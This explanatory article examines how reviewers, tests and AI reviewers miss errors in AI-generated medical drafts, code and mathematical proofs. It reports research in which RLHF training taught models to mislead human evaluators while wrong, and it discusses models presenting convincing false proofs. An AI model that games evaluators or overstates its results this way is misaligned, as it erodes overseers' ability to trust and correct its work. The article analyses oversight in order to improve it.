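People can lose the whole benefit of a better AI system if they check its output less, as in the price-quote example. But when reviewers already miss most errors, a better system is almost certain to help. Reviewers who catch 13.6% of errors, as the testers did, let 864 of every 1,000 through. If the system made half as many errors, 500 would get through even if the reviewers stopped reading altogether.

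The same problem arises when a company adds an automated check before human review. If a classifier removes 89% of the dangerous commands before the user sees them, the user encounters dangerous commands about one-ninth as often and is less likely to catch each one than they would be without the classifier.

An average error rate also doesn't show how rare each kind of error is. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports data from a mobile game in which players inspect luggage. Players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The rarest items may also have been harder to see. Still, a reviewer used to an AI system's common mistakes could easily miss a kind that comes up once a year.

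### Doctors and AI-drafted messages

Doctors in many hospitals now receive AI-drafted replies to their patients' messages. The doctor can edit a draft, send it as it is or write a new reply. The doctor's review matters because a bad draft could give harmful advice or fail to tell a patient to seek urgent care.

Mass General Brigham's *Pitfalls and opportunities for generative AI in patient messaging systems* reports that 58% of the drafts by GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, were acceptable without editing, and 7%, or about one in 14, would have been unsafe if left unedited. People miss many targets in visual searches when targets are this rare, though reading a message is a different task. A message can also be unsafe because of what it leaves out, in which case the doctor has no error on the page to notice.

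Doctors approve AI-drafted replies less readily than programmers approve commands. Physician's Weekly reports that in a pilot by Patricia Garcia and colleagues, 162 primary care and gastroenterology clinicians used an average of 20% of the drafts they were given. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, which covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies, reports that clinicians in other live pilots also used few of the drafts, and that nearly all drafts needed editing before they could be sent.

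An edit is better evidence of reading than a click on "approve", but it doesn't show that the doctor checked the medical advice. Drafts were generally longer than the replies clinicians write themselves, so some edits may only have shortened them. The low rate of use is also hard to interpret. Doctors may have rejected the worst drafts, which would make the ones they used safer than average. Or they may have ignored the drafts and written replies as usual, in which case the low rate isn't evidence of how well they spot mistakes.

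Careful review can also cancel out the time a draft saves. Researchers at Dartmouth College analysed 146,000 conversations between 10,105 patients and their primary care doctors, using a tool that compares AI-written replies with real ones. They concluded that doctors may spend more time editing drafts than they would writing their own replies (Dartmouth, *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, 2026). In the pilot by Garcia and colleagues, the time clinicians spent reading and writing messages did not change.

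Suppose a doctor answers 40 messages a day and needs three minutes to write each reply. If checking a draft against the patient's records and correcting it takes three and a half minutes, using the drafts adds 20 minutes to the doctor's day. A doctor who skims each draft for 30 seconds and sends it saves 100 minutes. Careful doctors would then have good reason to stop using the drafts, and more of the remaining users would be doctors who skim. The pilots can't show whether this happened, because a low average rate of use could come from every doctor using a few drafts or from a few doctors using most of them.

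## Code defects that reviewers and tests miss

Someone who reads every draft or command carefully can still miss errors. To measure the detection rate, d, among people who do check, researchers plant defects, called seeded defects, in code, ask programmers to review it, and count how many report each one.

### What careful reviewers find

In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021) planted security flaws in a Java program that manages employees' holidays. The researchers wrote the code themselves, before today's AI coding tools existed, so the experiment gives a baseline for human-written code. The 146 participants, 105 of whom had at least three years of professional experience, each reviewed a change of about 140 lines. They thought the study was about improving code review in general. The researchers excluded anyone who skipped or skimmed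 the review.

Eighty participants reviewed a version of the program that pasted whatever the user typed into a database query. A user who typed a fragment of database code instead of an employee number could make the query match every employee. Programmers call this attack SQL injection, and textbooks cover it. The other 66 participants reviewed a version that accepted a number without checking its range, so a user could benefit by entering a negative one. In a holiday system, for example, a request for minus five days might add five days to an employee's balance.

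After the first review, the researchers told participants that the code contained a vulnerability, but not what kind or where. Those who had missed it could look again.

| Result | SQL injection (80 people) | Unchecked number (66 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Found it in the first review | 52 (65%) | 14 (21%) |
| Found it after the warning | 13 (16%) | 7 (11%) |
| Never found it | 15 (19%) | 45 (68%) |

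Both flaws come from trusting user input, and a similar check would fix either. Participants could see all the code they needed to spot them. But many recognised the SQL injection because they had seen the pattern before, while to find the unchecked number they had to imagine what a dishonest user might type.

The warning helped almost half of the people who had missed the SQL injection. They seem to have known enough to spot it but been looking for something else, and most of them said they had needed a reminder to think about security. The warning helped only 7 of the 52 who had missed the unchecked number. Some of that group mistook an ordinary bug, which the researchers had also planted, for the vulnerability. Telling reviewers to look for security problems may therefore help a team catch many more familiar flaws but few more unfamiliar ones.

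Only 76 of the 146 participants (52%) found the ordinary bug, a mishandled special case of the kind Google's guidelines tell reviewers to look for. Nobody who missed it the first time found it on the second look.

Reviewers at work could catch a larger or smaller share of defects than these participants did. The share might be smaller because most real changes are probably fine, whereas every version of the code here contained a defect, and people miss more of what they rarely see. Reviewers at work may also check many changes in a day, while participants reviewed only one. But a colleague reviewing familiar code might catch more, because they know the program and have something to lose if a flaw gets through, unlike the participants.

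Other research on human-written code is mixed. Braz and colleagues cite an experiment by Edmundson and colleagues in which people did poorly even when they were specifically looking for security flaws in a web application. They also cite an analysis in which only about 1% of review comments on Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, concerned possible security flaws. But a study of more than 3,000 open-source projects concluded that code review reduces security bugs.

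### A flaw that reads as correct

Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, asked programmers to write a function that opens a file but never one outside a folder called "/safedir". The AI assistant in the study often produced code that worked like this:

```python
def open_safe(path):
    if not path.startswith("/safedir"):
        return None
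    return open(path)
```

The function opens the file if its path begins with "/safedir" and returns nothing otherwise. A reviewer who compares the code with the instructions will see that they match almost word for word. The code also passes the two most obvious tests, since it opens "/safedir/notes.txt" and refuses "/etc/passwd", a system file in another folder.

The code is flawed because it checks the text of the path, while the computer opens whatever file the path leads to. Since ".." means "go up one folder", the path "/safedir/../etc/passwd" begins with the right characters but leads out of the folder to the system file. Programmers call this path traversal. A link inside the folder can also lead to a file outside it, and "/safedir-old/salaries.txt" passes the check although it is in a different folder.

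A safer version first works out where the path really leads and then checks the result, with a slash after the folder's name:

```python
def open_safe(path):
    real = os.path.realpath(path)
    if not real.startswith("/safedir/"):
        return None
    return open(real)
```

Even this version has a gap if an attacker can change the folder's contents between the check and the moment the file opens.

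To find the original flaw, reviewers have to notice that a line is missing, because every existing line does what it appears to do. That takes knowledge of how paths work and some thought about how someone might abuse them. The unchecked number in the experiment by Braz and colleagues was the same kind of flaw, and only a fifth of reviewers found it unprompted.

### Confidence in an assistant's code

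Perry and colleagues studied 47 participants, mostly students, and randomly gave 33 of them an assistant based on Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code. The other 14 worked without it, and everyone could search the web. Like developers who launch an agent today, the participants with the assistant were the first and sometimes the only people to judge its code.

| Task | Secure answers with the assistant | Secure answers without it |
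|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt a text | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message digitally | 3% | 21% |
| Open files in one folder only | 12% | 29% |
| Add a record to a database | 36% | 50% |

In the database task, 36% of the people with the assistant wrote code that was vulnerable to SQL injection, compared with 7% of those without it. On a fifth task, in C, the two groups' answers were about equally secure.

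The people with the assistant nevertheless thought their answers were more secure, on average, in all five tasks. Among people whose encryption code was insecure, those with the assistant rated their code's security at 3.5 on average, and those without it rated theirs at 2.0. The participants who did best seem to have trusted the assistant least. In the folder task, people with secure answers rated their trust in the assistant to write secure code at 1.5, and people with insecure answers rated it at 4.0. Across the tasks, 87% of the secure answers needed substantial changes to the assistant's code. These results don't prove that suspicion made people careful, because people who knew more about security would have been both more suspicious and better at fixing the code.

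The study is small, and the 21% of people who signed a message securely without the assistant were only three people. Once the researchers combined the tasks and adjusted for participants' backgrounds, the assistant's effect fell just short of statistical significance. Codex is also far less capable than current systems, which probably make these mistakes less often. The results on confidence may be less outdated, because they concern how people judge code that someone else wrote for them and that seems to work.

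One participant's signing code wouldn't run because a line was missing. The participant added the line, wrote some tests, and submitted the code once it passed them. The tests checked only whether the function signed messages, not whether the method was secure, so they couldn't have exposed the security flaw.

### Security changes that teams merged with flaws

AI systems still write code with flaws like these. In *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests*, Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues (2026) selected 675 security-related pull requests from the 33,596 AI-written ones that Duma and colleagues studied. They scanned each project before and after the change with Semgrep, which searches code for patterns known to be risky. The changes introduced at least one new alert in 104 cases (15.4%), although many of them were meant to make the software safer.

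Rabbi and colleagues list the results by AI agent. Adding them up gives the following totals.

| What happened to the pull request | Number | With a new alert |
|---|---|---|
| Merged | 354 | 51 (14%) |
| Rejected | 219 | 29 (13%) |
| Still open | 102 | 24 (24%) |

Alerts were about as common among rejected pull requests as among merged ones, which suggests that reviewers were not generally noticing these flaws and rejecting the changes because of them. Teams often rejected pull requests for other reasons, such as missing tests or stalled discussion. They did reject the pull request with the most alerts (109).

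Path traversal was the most common alert in the merged work of three of the five agents, and at least 57 of the 87 path traversal alerts were in merged pull requests.

These figures reflect whether anyone reviewed the code, as well as whether reviewers noticed the flaws and acted on them. Most of the 33,596 pull requests had no recorded review, so many of the flaws may have been merged because nobody looked. Semgrep flags code that resembles a known problem, so an alert doesn't prove a vulnerability, and some reviewers may have seen the risk and correctly judged it harmless. Still, the teams could have seen all of these alerts by running a scan, without reading the code.

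### Whether the author matters

Most developers in Rahman and colleagues' survey said they trusted AI-written code less. Experiments that attach different labels to the same code have had mixed results, and two recent ones found no clear sign of this distrust.

Singh, Sovrano and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions*, asked 385 people to review a set of changes and accept or reject a suggested revision. Some participants saw simple code and others saw complex code. The researchers varied whether the suggestion was correct and whether it was labelled as written by a human or an AI. People accepted incorrect suggestions more often when the code was complex. The researchers found no statistical evidence that the label had an effect or that it changed the effect of complexity.

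Complexity is a concern for AI-written code because changes seem to be getting larger, as they did at the company that He and colleagues studied. A large change can still be simple, but experiments on human-written code have found that reviewers do better on smaller changes.

In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases*, Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026) had 447 Microsoft engineers each review the same four pieces of code, three of which contained planted bugs. Each piece was labeled with its author's seniority (junior or very senior) and whether the author had used AI. The AI label had no detectable effect on how good or secure the engineers thought the code was, but they rated identical code as lower in quality, less readable and less secure when it was labeled as a junior engineer's.

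Of these engineers, 97.8% used AI to write code themselves, so people who use it less might react differently. Some may also have overlooked the note. The researchers measured ratings and numbers of comments, so the experiment doesn't give a detection rate. But some participants, who were experienced reviewers and knew they were in a study, left no comment even on code with planted bugs. Partway through, the researchers made a comment compulsory.

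Butler and colleagues describe two earlier experiments that did find a penalty for AI. At a large Chinese technology company, Gai and colleagues found that reviewers rated engineers 9% less competent if they had used AI, and that the penalty came from reviewers who had not adopted AI themselves. Huang and colleagues found that students rejected code changes more often when the changes were labeled as machine-written, but that experiment predates today's language models.

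Tang and colleagues ran a laboratory study of 28 students, which Rahman and colleagues summarise. Participants who knew that a language model had written the code did more of some kinds of checking and performed better. The study is small, but participants had to find and repair faults, and telling people that a model wrote the code may be more likely to help with that kind of task.

The experiments by Singh and Butler and their colleagues kept the code the same and changed only the label, so they can show whether people treat AI-written code differently, but not whether its faults are harder to see. Diomidis Spinellis thinks the faults are harder to see. In *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard* (2026), he argues that people who change a program by hand have to understand it, because otherwise the change usually fails, whereas reviewers can approve a finished change that has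 passed its tests while wrongly believing that they understand it. People are generally poor judges of how well they understand things. In one psychology study, students overestimated how well they could explain devices such as a sewing machine or a can opener.

Spinellis also thinks language models make different kinds of mistakes from people. A reviewer who thinks differently from a human programmer can often notice the programmer's slips and misunderstandings. A language model produces the most probable text, so its code looks right even when it is wrong.

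*A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (Gao, Tahir and colleagues, 2026) reviews 126 studies and describes a survey of 34 practitioners and researchers who work with such code. Most respondents found most bugs easy to identify. The hard ones came from misunderstood requests, unconfirmed assumptions and forgotten special cases, and they resembled the bugs that developers make.

AI systems could still lower the detection rate by making fewer obvious mistakes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people write 100 faulty changes, 60 with obvious faults and 40 with subtle ones. Reviewers notice 90% of the obvious faults and 20% of the subtle ones, or 62 in all. If an AI system doing the same work makes only 6 obvious mistakes but still makes 40 subtle ones, reviewers notice about 13 of its 46 faults. The detection rate falls from 62% to 29%, although the number of missed faults also falls, from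 38 to about 33. A low detection rate can therefore mean that reviewers are careless or that there are fewer obvious faults to find.

### Training on human approval

The way companies train AI systems could also make errors harder to spot. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind they approve. People can approve a wrong answer if they don't notice the error, so training can make a model's wrong answers more convincing as well as making its answers right more often.

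If 30% of a model's answers are wrong, and evaluators approve every right answer and notice half of the errors, they approve 85% of the answers. The table shows two changes in the model that would each raise approval to 90%.

| Model | Wrong answers | Errors noticed | Answers approved | Wrong among the approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 30% | half | 85% | 18% |
| Makes fewer errors | 20% | half | 90% | 11% |
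| Makes its errors more convincing | 30% | a third | 90% | 22% |

Training that rewards only approval gives a more accurate model no advantage over a more convincing one. But people who rely on approved answers would encounter twice as many errors with the more convincing model.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reports experiments in question answering and programming in which training with an imperfect reward taught models to exploit evaluators' weaknesses and persuade them even when the models were wrong. The researchers also tried rewarding correct answers and programs that passed all their tests. This made the models more accurate and had fewer side effects, but evaluators' approval rose only slightly or fell. In question answering, the models had no incentive to explain themselves well, and evaluators often said they were unsure about answers.

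The study is from 2024, so it is weak evidence of how strong the effect is in current coding systems. But if training on approval does work this way, equally careful reviewers may catch a smaller share of errors in later models than researchers measured in an earlier one, because the remaining errors would be the ones people tend to miss.

Rewarding a model for passing tests avoids the weaknesses of human evaluators, but the model could learn to exploit weaknesses in the tests.

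### Tests in place of reading

An automated test runs a program on chosen inputs and compares the results with the expected ones. Tests aren't affected by fatigue or complacency, and a team can run thousands of them on every change, so many teams rely on them to check much of the code that nobody reads. But a test can detect only the errors that its inputs trigger. For example, testing the folder function with two ordinary paths won't detect a path traversal flaw, however often the tests run.

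Some of the best evidence on how much tests miss concerns SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark of 500 problems taken from GitHub. An AI system receives a description of each problem and writes a patch, a code change meant to fix it. The problem counts as solved if the patch passes a set of tests, which people had screened for fairness.

For a project called SWE-ABS, other researchers wrote stronger tests for the same problems. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) used the project's published results to count the patches from 39 AI agents that had passed the original tests. Of those 14,446 patches, 2,682 (18.6%) failed the stronger tests. At that average rate, a system that solved 80% of the problems according to the original tests would solve only about 65% according to the stronger ones.

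The stronger tests also have faults. SWE-ABS derived them from each project's official fix, partly with a language model, and such tests can demand something that the problem description never mentioned. SWE-ABS inspected all 500 problems by hand and repaired tests in 53 of them. Shen and colleagues then rechecked the verdicts on 90 patches for Django, a tool for building websites, using language models and their own reading, and changed 11 of them.

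Eight patches that had failed the stronger tests turned out to be acceptable. Seven of them had failed over a detail of the official fix that the problem did not specify, such as the wording of a message, and the eighth had failed because the test was broken. Three patches that had passed both sets of tests turned out to be wrong, because each did not handle some input that the official fix handled and no test covered. After these corrections, Shen and colleagues counted 55 of the 90 patches as wrong, though for 32 of them they thought the problem description might not require the behavior that the failing test checked.

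The share of passing patches that are wrong is therefore uncertain. In the original sample, 60 patches had failed the stronger tests, but only 23 of the 55 wrong patches were beyond dispute. If the ratio of 23 to 60 held for the whole benchmark, about 7% of the passing patches would be clearly wrong, not 18.6%. Wrong patches that no test caught would raise that figure. The sample covers a single project, so neither adjustment is reliable.

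The people who screened the benchmark, the researchers who strengthened its tests and those who rechecked the verdicts each found errors in the existing checks or left some in place. Meanwhile, developers had been using the benchmark's results to compare AI systems. Tests at an ordinary company usually get much less attention. Formal proofs can have the same problem if the computer has verified the wrong statement.

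Developers seem to know that passing tests isn't enough. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) asked reviewers how willing they would be to accept, without asking for more explanation, a change that had passed its automated tests. They were less willing when the change was AI-written, even for routine work. The gap was largest for changes that reorganise code without altering what it does, where tests can easily miss a hidden side effect. The researchers think their figures overstate the effect of AI authorship, because they always asked about human-written changes first and worded the two questions differently.

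In public projects, however, people often skip review for AI-written changes of exactly this kind, as Agarwal and colleagues found.

### AI systems as reviewers

Many teams, like those at the company He and colleagues studied, now ask a second AI system to review code that people don't have time to read. Shen and colleagues measured how well such a reviewer detects errors that tests missed. They gave the 90 Django patches to three Claude models from Anthropic. The models could read the code, run it and write their own tests, but they had no internet access and could not see the official fix. Each model reviewed every patch at three effort settings, which control how much work it does before answering.

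| Model | Wrong patches accepted at low effort | Wrong patches accepted at high effort |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67% | 45% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 65% | 49% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 78% | 51% |

Even the best setting let through almost half of the wrong patches. More effort helped, though the difference for Sonnet could be due to chance. False alarms were much less common. Across all models and settings, reviewers rejected correct patches in 27 of 315 reviews, or about 9%. When they rejected a wrong patch, they usually named the defect that the failing test had exposed, so most of these rejections were not lucky guesses.

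About 17% of the Django patches that pass the original tests fail the stronger ones. If a reviewer caught 55% of those and rejected nothing correct, about 8% of the patches it accepted would still be wrong. That would halve the error rate at little cost. The 270 reviews by Opus, the largest of the three models, cost $23.30, or less than nine cents each. Nine cents pays for about five seconds of a person's time at the $60 an hour used in the permission-prompt example.

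These detection rates depend on the disputed verdicts, and without the 32 debatable patches the results no longer support the researchers' main conclusions about effort. Two of the three researchers work for a company whose product uses AI to review each change, although the results are unfavorable to such products. The study included only patches that had already passed tests, so an AI reviewer would probably catch a larger share of ordinary mistakes.

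The experiment had no human reviewers, so it can't show whether people would have done better on the same patches. Braz and colleagues' participants, who could not run the code, found 65% of the familiar flaws and 21% of the unfamiliar ones in a different program. A team that replaces its human reviewers with an AI system could therefore catch more defects or fewer, and it would need to plant defects in its own code to find out which.

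## Mathematical proofs that few people read closely

If an AI system proves that a statement holds for all whole numbers, the proof covers every number, including those that tests would leave out. But the proof may contain a mistake, and an expert can need weeks to find it.

### Informal and formal proofs

Mathematicians write most of their proofs informally, in ordinary language mixed with symbols. To prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, an author might write that the numbers are 2m and 2n for some whole numbers m and n, so their sum is 2(m + n), which is even. The author leaves out the rule that turns 2m + 2n into 2(m + n) because every reader knows it. Research papers leave out much bigger steps, and the reader has to judge whether someone could fill them in.

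In a formal proof, the author writes the theorem and every step in a language with exact rules, so that a proof assistant such as Lean can check it. Each step has to follow from a few basic assumptions, called axioms, or from theorems that Lean has already checked. If any step doesn't follow, Lean rejects the proof, even if the argument seems plausible or the author is famous.

Formal proofs have been rare because writing one used to take an expert much longer than writing the informal version. AI systems can now do much of this work. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*, an OpenAI model took about 88 hours to produce its proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, and 17 more hours to formalise and verify it. In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues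 propose formal proofs as a remedy for language models' unreliability in mathematics. If the remedy works, people may be able to trust AI proofs without reading them closely.

### How mathematicians come to accept a proof

Without a formal proof, whether a theorem is accepted depends on its readers. Mathematicians have settled what is true by consensus for centuries, as the mathematician Melissa Lee notes in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026). As part of this process, a journal's editor asks one or more experts, called referees, to judge a paper. In his opinion piece *Desperately Seeking Mathematical Truth* (2008), the number theorist Melvyn Nathanson described referees who read the introduction and the theorems, glance at the proofs and recommend publication if everything seems fine. He thought this was common but had not measured it, and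 some referees do check every line.

Keith Weber (2008), in *How Mathematicians Determine If an Argument Is a Valid Proof*, observed eight mathematicians as they judged a set of arguments. They checked some doubtful steps by working out a rigorous proof of their own, and others by reasoning informally or trying examples. How they checked depended partly on whether a student or a mathematician had written the argument.

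For *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs* (2012), Matthew Inglis and Lara Alcock recorded the eye movements of mathematicians and new undergraduates as they read proofs. The mathematicians looked back and forth between consecutive lines more than the undergraduates did, probably because they were working out the unstated reason for each step. Even so, the mathematicians sometimes disagreed about whether a short argument was valid.

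That disagreement turned out to be common. In a later study, *On Mathematicians' Different Standards When Evaluating Elementary Proofs* (Inglis, Alcock, Weber and Mejía-Ramos, 2013), 109 research mathematicians were substantially divided over whether to accept one argument from undergraduate calculus. Applied mathematicians accepted it more often than pure mathematicians, so part of the dispute was about how much detail a proof needs. Those who had accepted the argument usually still did after the researchers showed them an objection that other mathematicians had raised.

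### An error that stood for years

In *The Origins and Motivations of Univalent Foundations* (2014), the Fields Medal-winning mathematician Vladimir Voevodsky described two errors in his own work. One was in a paper from the early 1990s that he and others built on. Groups of mathematicians studied the paper in seminars from 1993. In 1999 and 2000, Voevodsky lectured on the subject while another mathematician, Pierre Deligne, took notes and checked every step. Voevodsky discovered only then that a key lemma (a smaller result used to prove a larger one) was false. He proved a weaker lemma that was enough for all the applications, and published the corrected argument in 2006.

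Many people had looked at the paper, but not in depth. Voevodsky did not think this happened by chance. He wrote that a technical argument by a trusted author, if it resembles arguments known to be correct, "is hardly ever checked in detail".

In the other case, somebody did notice a problem. Voevodsky and Mikhail Kapranov published a theorem around 1990, and in 1998 Carlos Simpson posted an argument that it could not be true. Simpson couldn't point to the faulty step, so it was unclear which side had made a mistake. Other mathematicians stopped using the result, but nobody pressed the two men to settle it. Voevodsky went on believing his theorem until the autumn of 2013, 15 years after Simpson's post. He became a leading advocate of proofs that a computer can check.

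These cases show that readers sometimes trust a proof's author instead of reading the proof, but an AI system has no comparable track record to trust. The cases don't show how common lasting errors are.

### Experts who check AI mathematics

AI proofs have improved so quickly that older grades are a poor guide to current systems. In summer 2025, graders at the MathArena project found that none of five publicly available models had produced a completely correct solution to any problem from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, according to Today Headline's *Mathematicians Question AI Performance at International Math Olympiad*. OpenAI and Google DeepMind meanwhile announced that their unreleased models had solved five of the six problems. The mathematics professor who wrote the article found chatbots' arguments usually correct on standard topics but "subtly wrong at the cutting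 edge".

Someone still has to grade the newer systems' proofs, and research problems are harder to grade than Olympiad problems because they have no model solution. In *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), OpenAI presented its model's attempts at ten research-level problems set by leading mathematicians and said that correctness was hard to establish without expert review.

People can also make false claims about a correct proof. In October 2025, the OpenAI manager Kevin Weil announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" Erdős problems, which are among the many questions that the mathematician Paul Erdős left behind. Other OpenAI researchers repeated the claim. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, then explained that "open" on his site meant only that he didn't know of a solution, as SoylentNews reported. GPT-5 had found existing papers that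 he had missed. Checking the proofs could not have revealed this error, though emailing Bloom probably would have.

Experts make mistakes even in answer keys that they know others will rely on. The research organisation Epoch AI tests AI systems with FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems. Mathematicians write the problems and answers, and other mathematicians review them. In June 2026 Epoch AI published a corrected version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. A faulty problem doesn't necessarily have a wrong answer, so fewer than 42% of the answers may have been wrong. But the problems were short compared with a research paper, and the people who checked them were specialists with a reason to be careful. A substantial share of errors therefore probably survives expert approval.

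### 722 manuscripts in one day

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model on 372 groups of related results. The company had given the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant enough, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. The manuscripts include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about the limits of computation, and major progress towards the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. The average result took about as much computing power as three hours of work by ChatGPT Pro.

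About 42% of the main results have a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). If each of the 372 groups has one main result, about 156 results have a formal proof and 216 don't. OpenAI calls the manuscripts raw research data and accepts that some of the results without a Lean proof could contain errors. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the company promises to fix errors quickly and will post corrections as new versions while keeping the old ones public. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that a company representative put the share of results published without full verification at about 50%. This is a little lower than the 58% without a Lean proof, perhaps because the representative was counting differently.

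Two months earlier, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* had taken responsibility for the correctness of ten results, each of which came with a Lean proof. The document ran to 249 pages, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026). Between August and October, the number of formalised results rose about fifteenfold, but the share of results with a formal proof fell from all of them to fewer than half. Similarly, at the company that He and colleagues studied, people commented on more pull requests than before but on a smaller share of them.

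OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day after releasing them because of a sign error, which invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). It also revised 14 others to fix problems with their proofs, statements, assumptions or citations. Infobae reports that outside experts found the sign error, while Fakti reports that OpenAI found the problems in an internal audit. If OpenAI did find them within a day of publishing, it could probably have found them before.

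It is unknown how many of the 722 manuscripts an outside mathematician has read closely. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* described the results as "confirmed" by the advisory group of mathematicians that OpenAI consulted, but International Business Times reports that the group has not endorsed them. If a referee needed 40 hours for each manuscript (an invented but modest figure for research mathematics), reading all 722 would take 28,880 hours, or about 14 years of full-time work.

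Some of the manuscripts are also hard to read. Lee describes a senior colleague who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. The mathematician Roland Bauerschmidt told *Scientific American* that some of the texts were AI slop, and that he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. Hector Pasten, another mathematician, found that the papers he looked at were better at citing other people's work. Lee also asked ChatGPT about the release, and it called at least one of the best-known results a serious hallucination. This is weak evidence against the result, since a chatbot may reject a claimed solution just because the problem is famous.

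### What the small number of errors shows

In *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz draws the opposite conclusion from the first days after the release. He argues that the model's own verification must be fairly good, because few mistakes had turned up even though many mathematicians would love to find one. He also points out that the three withdrawn manuscripts had no Lean proofs.

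His argument is strongest for the most famous results. Many specialists had a reason to read the Riemann hypothesis manuscript the day it appeared, and they would probably have found a gross error quickly. The argument is much weaker for the hundreds of other results, some of which answer questions so specific that several mathematicians doubt anyone at OpenAI thought of them. A low number of reported errors could mean few errors or few readers. Lee's colleague knew the problem well but gave up on the paper, so he would not have reported an error even if the proof had one.

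Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the proofs to be correct or fixable and some to contain errors, possibly serious. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve. These failures would help estimate how many of the published proofs are wrong, because a system that attempts thousands of hard problems has thousands of chances to produce a convincing wrong proof.

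Suppose the model correctly solves 400 of 4,000 problems, and for some of the other 3,600 it produces a wrong proof that passes the model's own checks. The figures in this example are invented, except for the 4,000.

| Unsolved problems with a convincing wrong proof | Wrong proofs | Share of claimed solutions that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 4 | 1% |
| 1% | 36 | 8% |
| 5% | 180 | 31% |

Even if a model wrongly claimed to have solved only one unsolved problem in 100, 8% of the solutions it claimed would be wrong. The prompt may have made such false claims more likely. According to Mowshowitz, the model was instructed to resolve each problem and present a full solution even if the problem was open. Those instructions leave a model little room to report that it got most of the way and then got stuck.

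Three withdrawals are consistent with every row of the table. They would be most of the wrong proofs in the first row and 2% of them in the last. Checking in Lean should eliminate wrong proofs from the part of the collection that OpenAI formalised, so the uncertainty is mostly about the proofs it didn't formalise.

### Checking one result at a time

Experts can check AI mathematics well when there isn't much of it. An OpenAI model disproved a long-standing conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. OpenAI reported that a group of outside mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a companion paper explaining it and its significance. Writing such an explanation requires understanding the argument, so it is much better evidence of a close check than an approval is.

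OpenAI moved back towards this approach on 26 October, when it announced three more results. One disproves the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption about how long any program must take to solve certain logic puzzles. Hundreds of papers rely on it. Three specialists are coordinating the checks, including Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who helped to develop the hypothesis in 1999. At the specialists' request, the company immediately published the written proof and a Lean version, according to Inc. Russia. Consultants recommended releasing another of the results, on how waves spread, as it was, so that researchers could study it themselves.

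OpenAI has not published the third proof, which concerns Yang–Mills theory, the basis of much of particle physics, and runs to 1,147 pages. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a committee of five physicists is deciding what to do with the proof and wants to be convinced it is correct before releasing it. A reader who checks five pages a day would need about 230 working days. The committee's check may be the most careful of the three, but mathematicians outside the committee can't take part, and the claim is already public.

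### What the Navier–Stokes proof establishes

OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result is the best test of whether formal proofs remove the need for close reading. On 8 September 2026 the company published a paper of more than 120 pages, along with a Lean proof. The paper claims that smooth solutions to the equations can break down in a finite time. Whether they can is one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each.

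Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, compared parts of the paper with the Lean proof and found mismatches. One concerns a lemma that limits the size of one function by the size of another. The paper's version assumes control of four additional derivatives (rates of change) of the second function. The closest theorem in the Lean proof assumes control of five, so it is weaker, and Lean has not checked the paper's version. The paper's short argument for four derivatives may still be sound.

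In the other example, the Lean proof has a different limit on the effect of pressure from the written proof and reaches it by a different method. ChatGPT helped to find both mismatches, in about three minutes each, but Bastounis and colleagues describe the manual checking as delicate and very time-consuming. They do not claim that the written proof is wrong.

They explain how such mismatches can arise with a simpler theorem: that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave ChatGPT this argument for it and asked for a Lean version:

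> The expression equals (x − 1)(x + 1)², and both factors are nonnegative.

The theorem is true, but the argument is wrong. At x = 0 the expression is 1, while (x − 1)(x + 1)² is −1. The correct factorisation is (x − 1)²(x + 1). ChatGPT produced a Lean proof with the correct factorisation, and Lean accepted it. Someone who saw only that Lean had accepted the "translation" could easily have concluded that the original argument was right.

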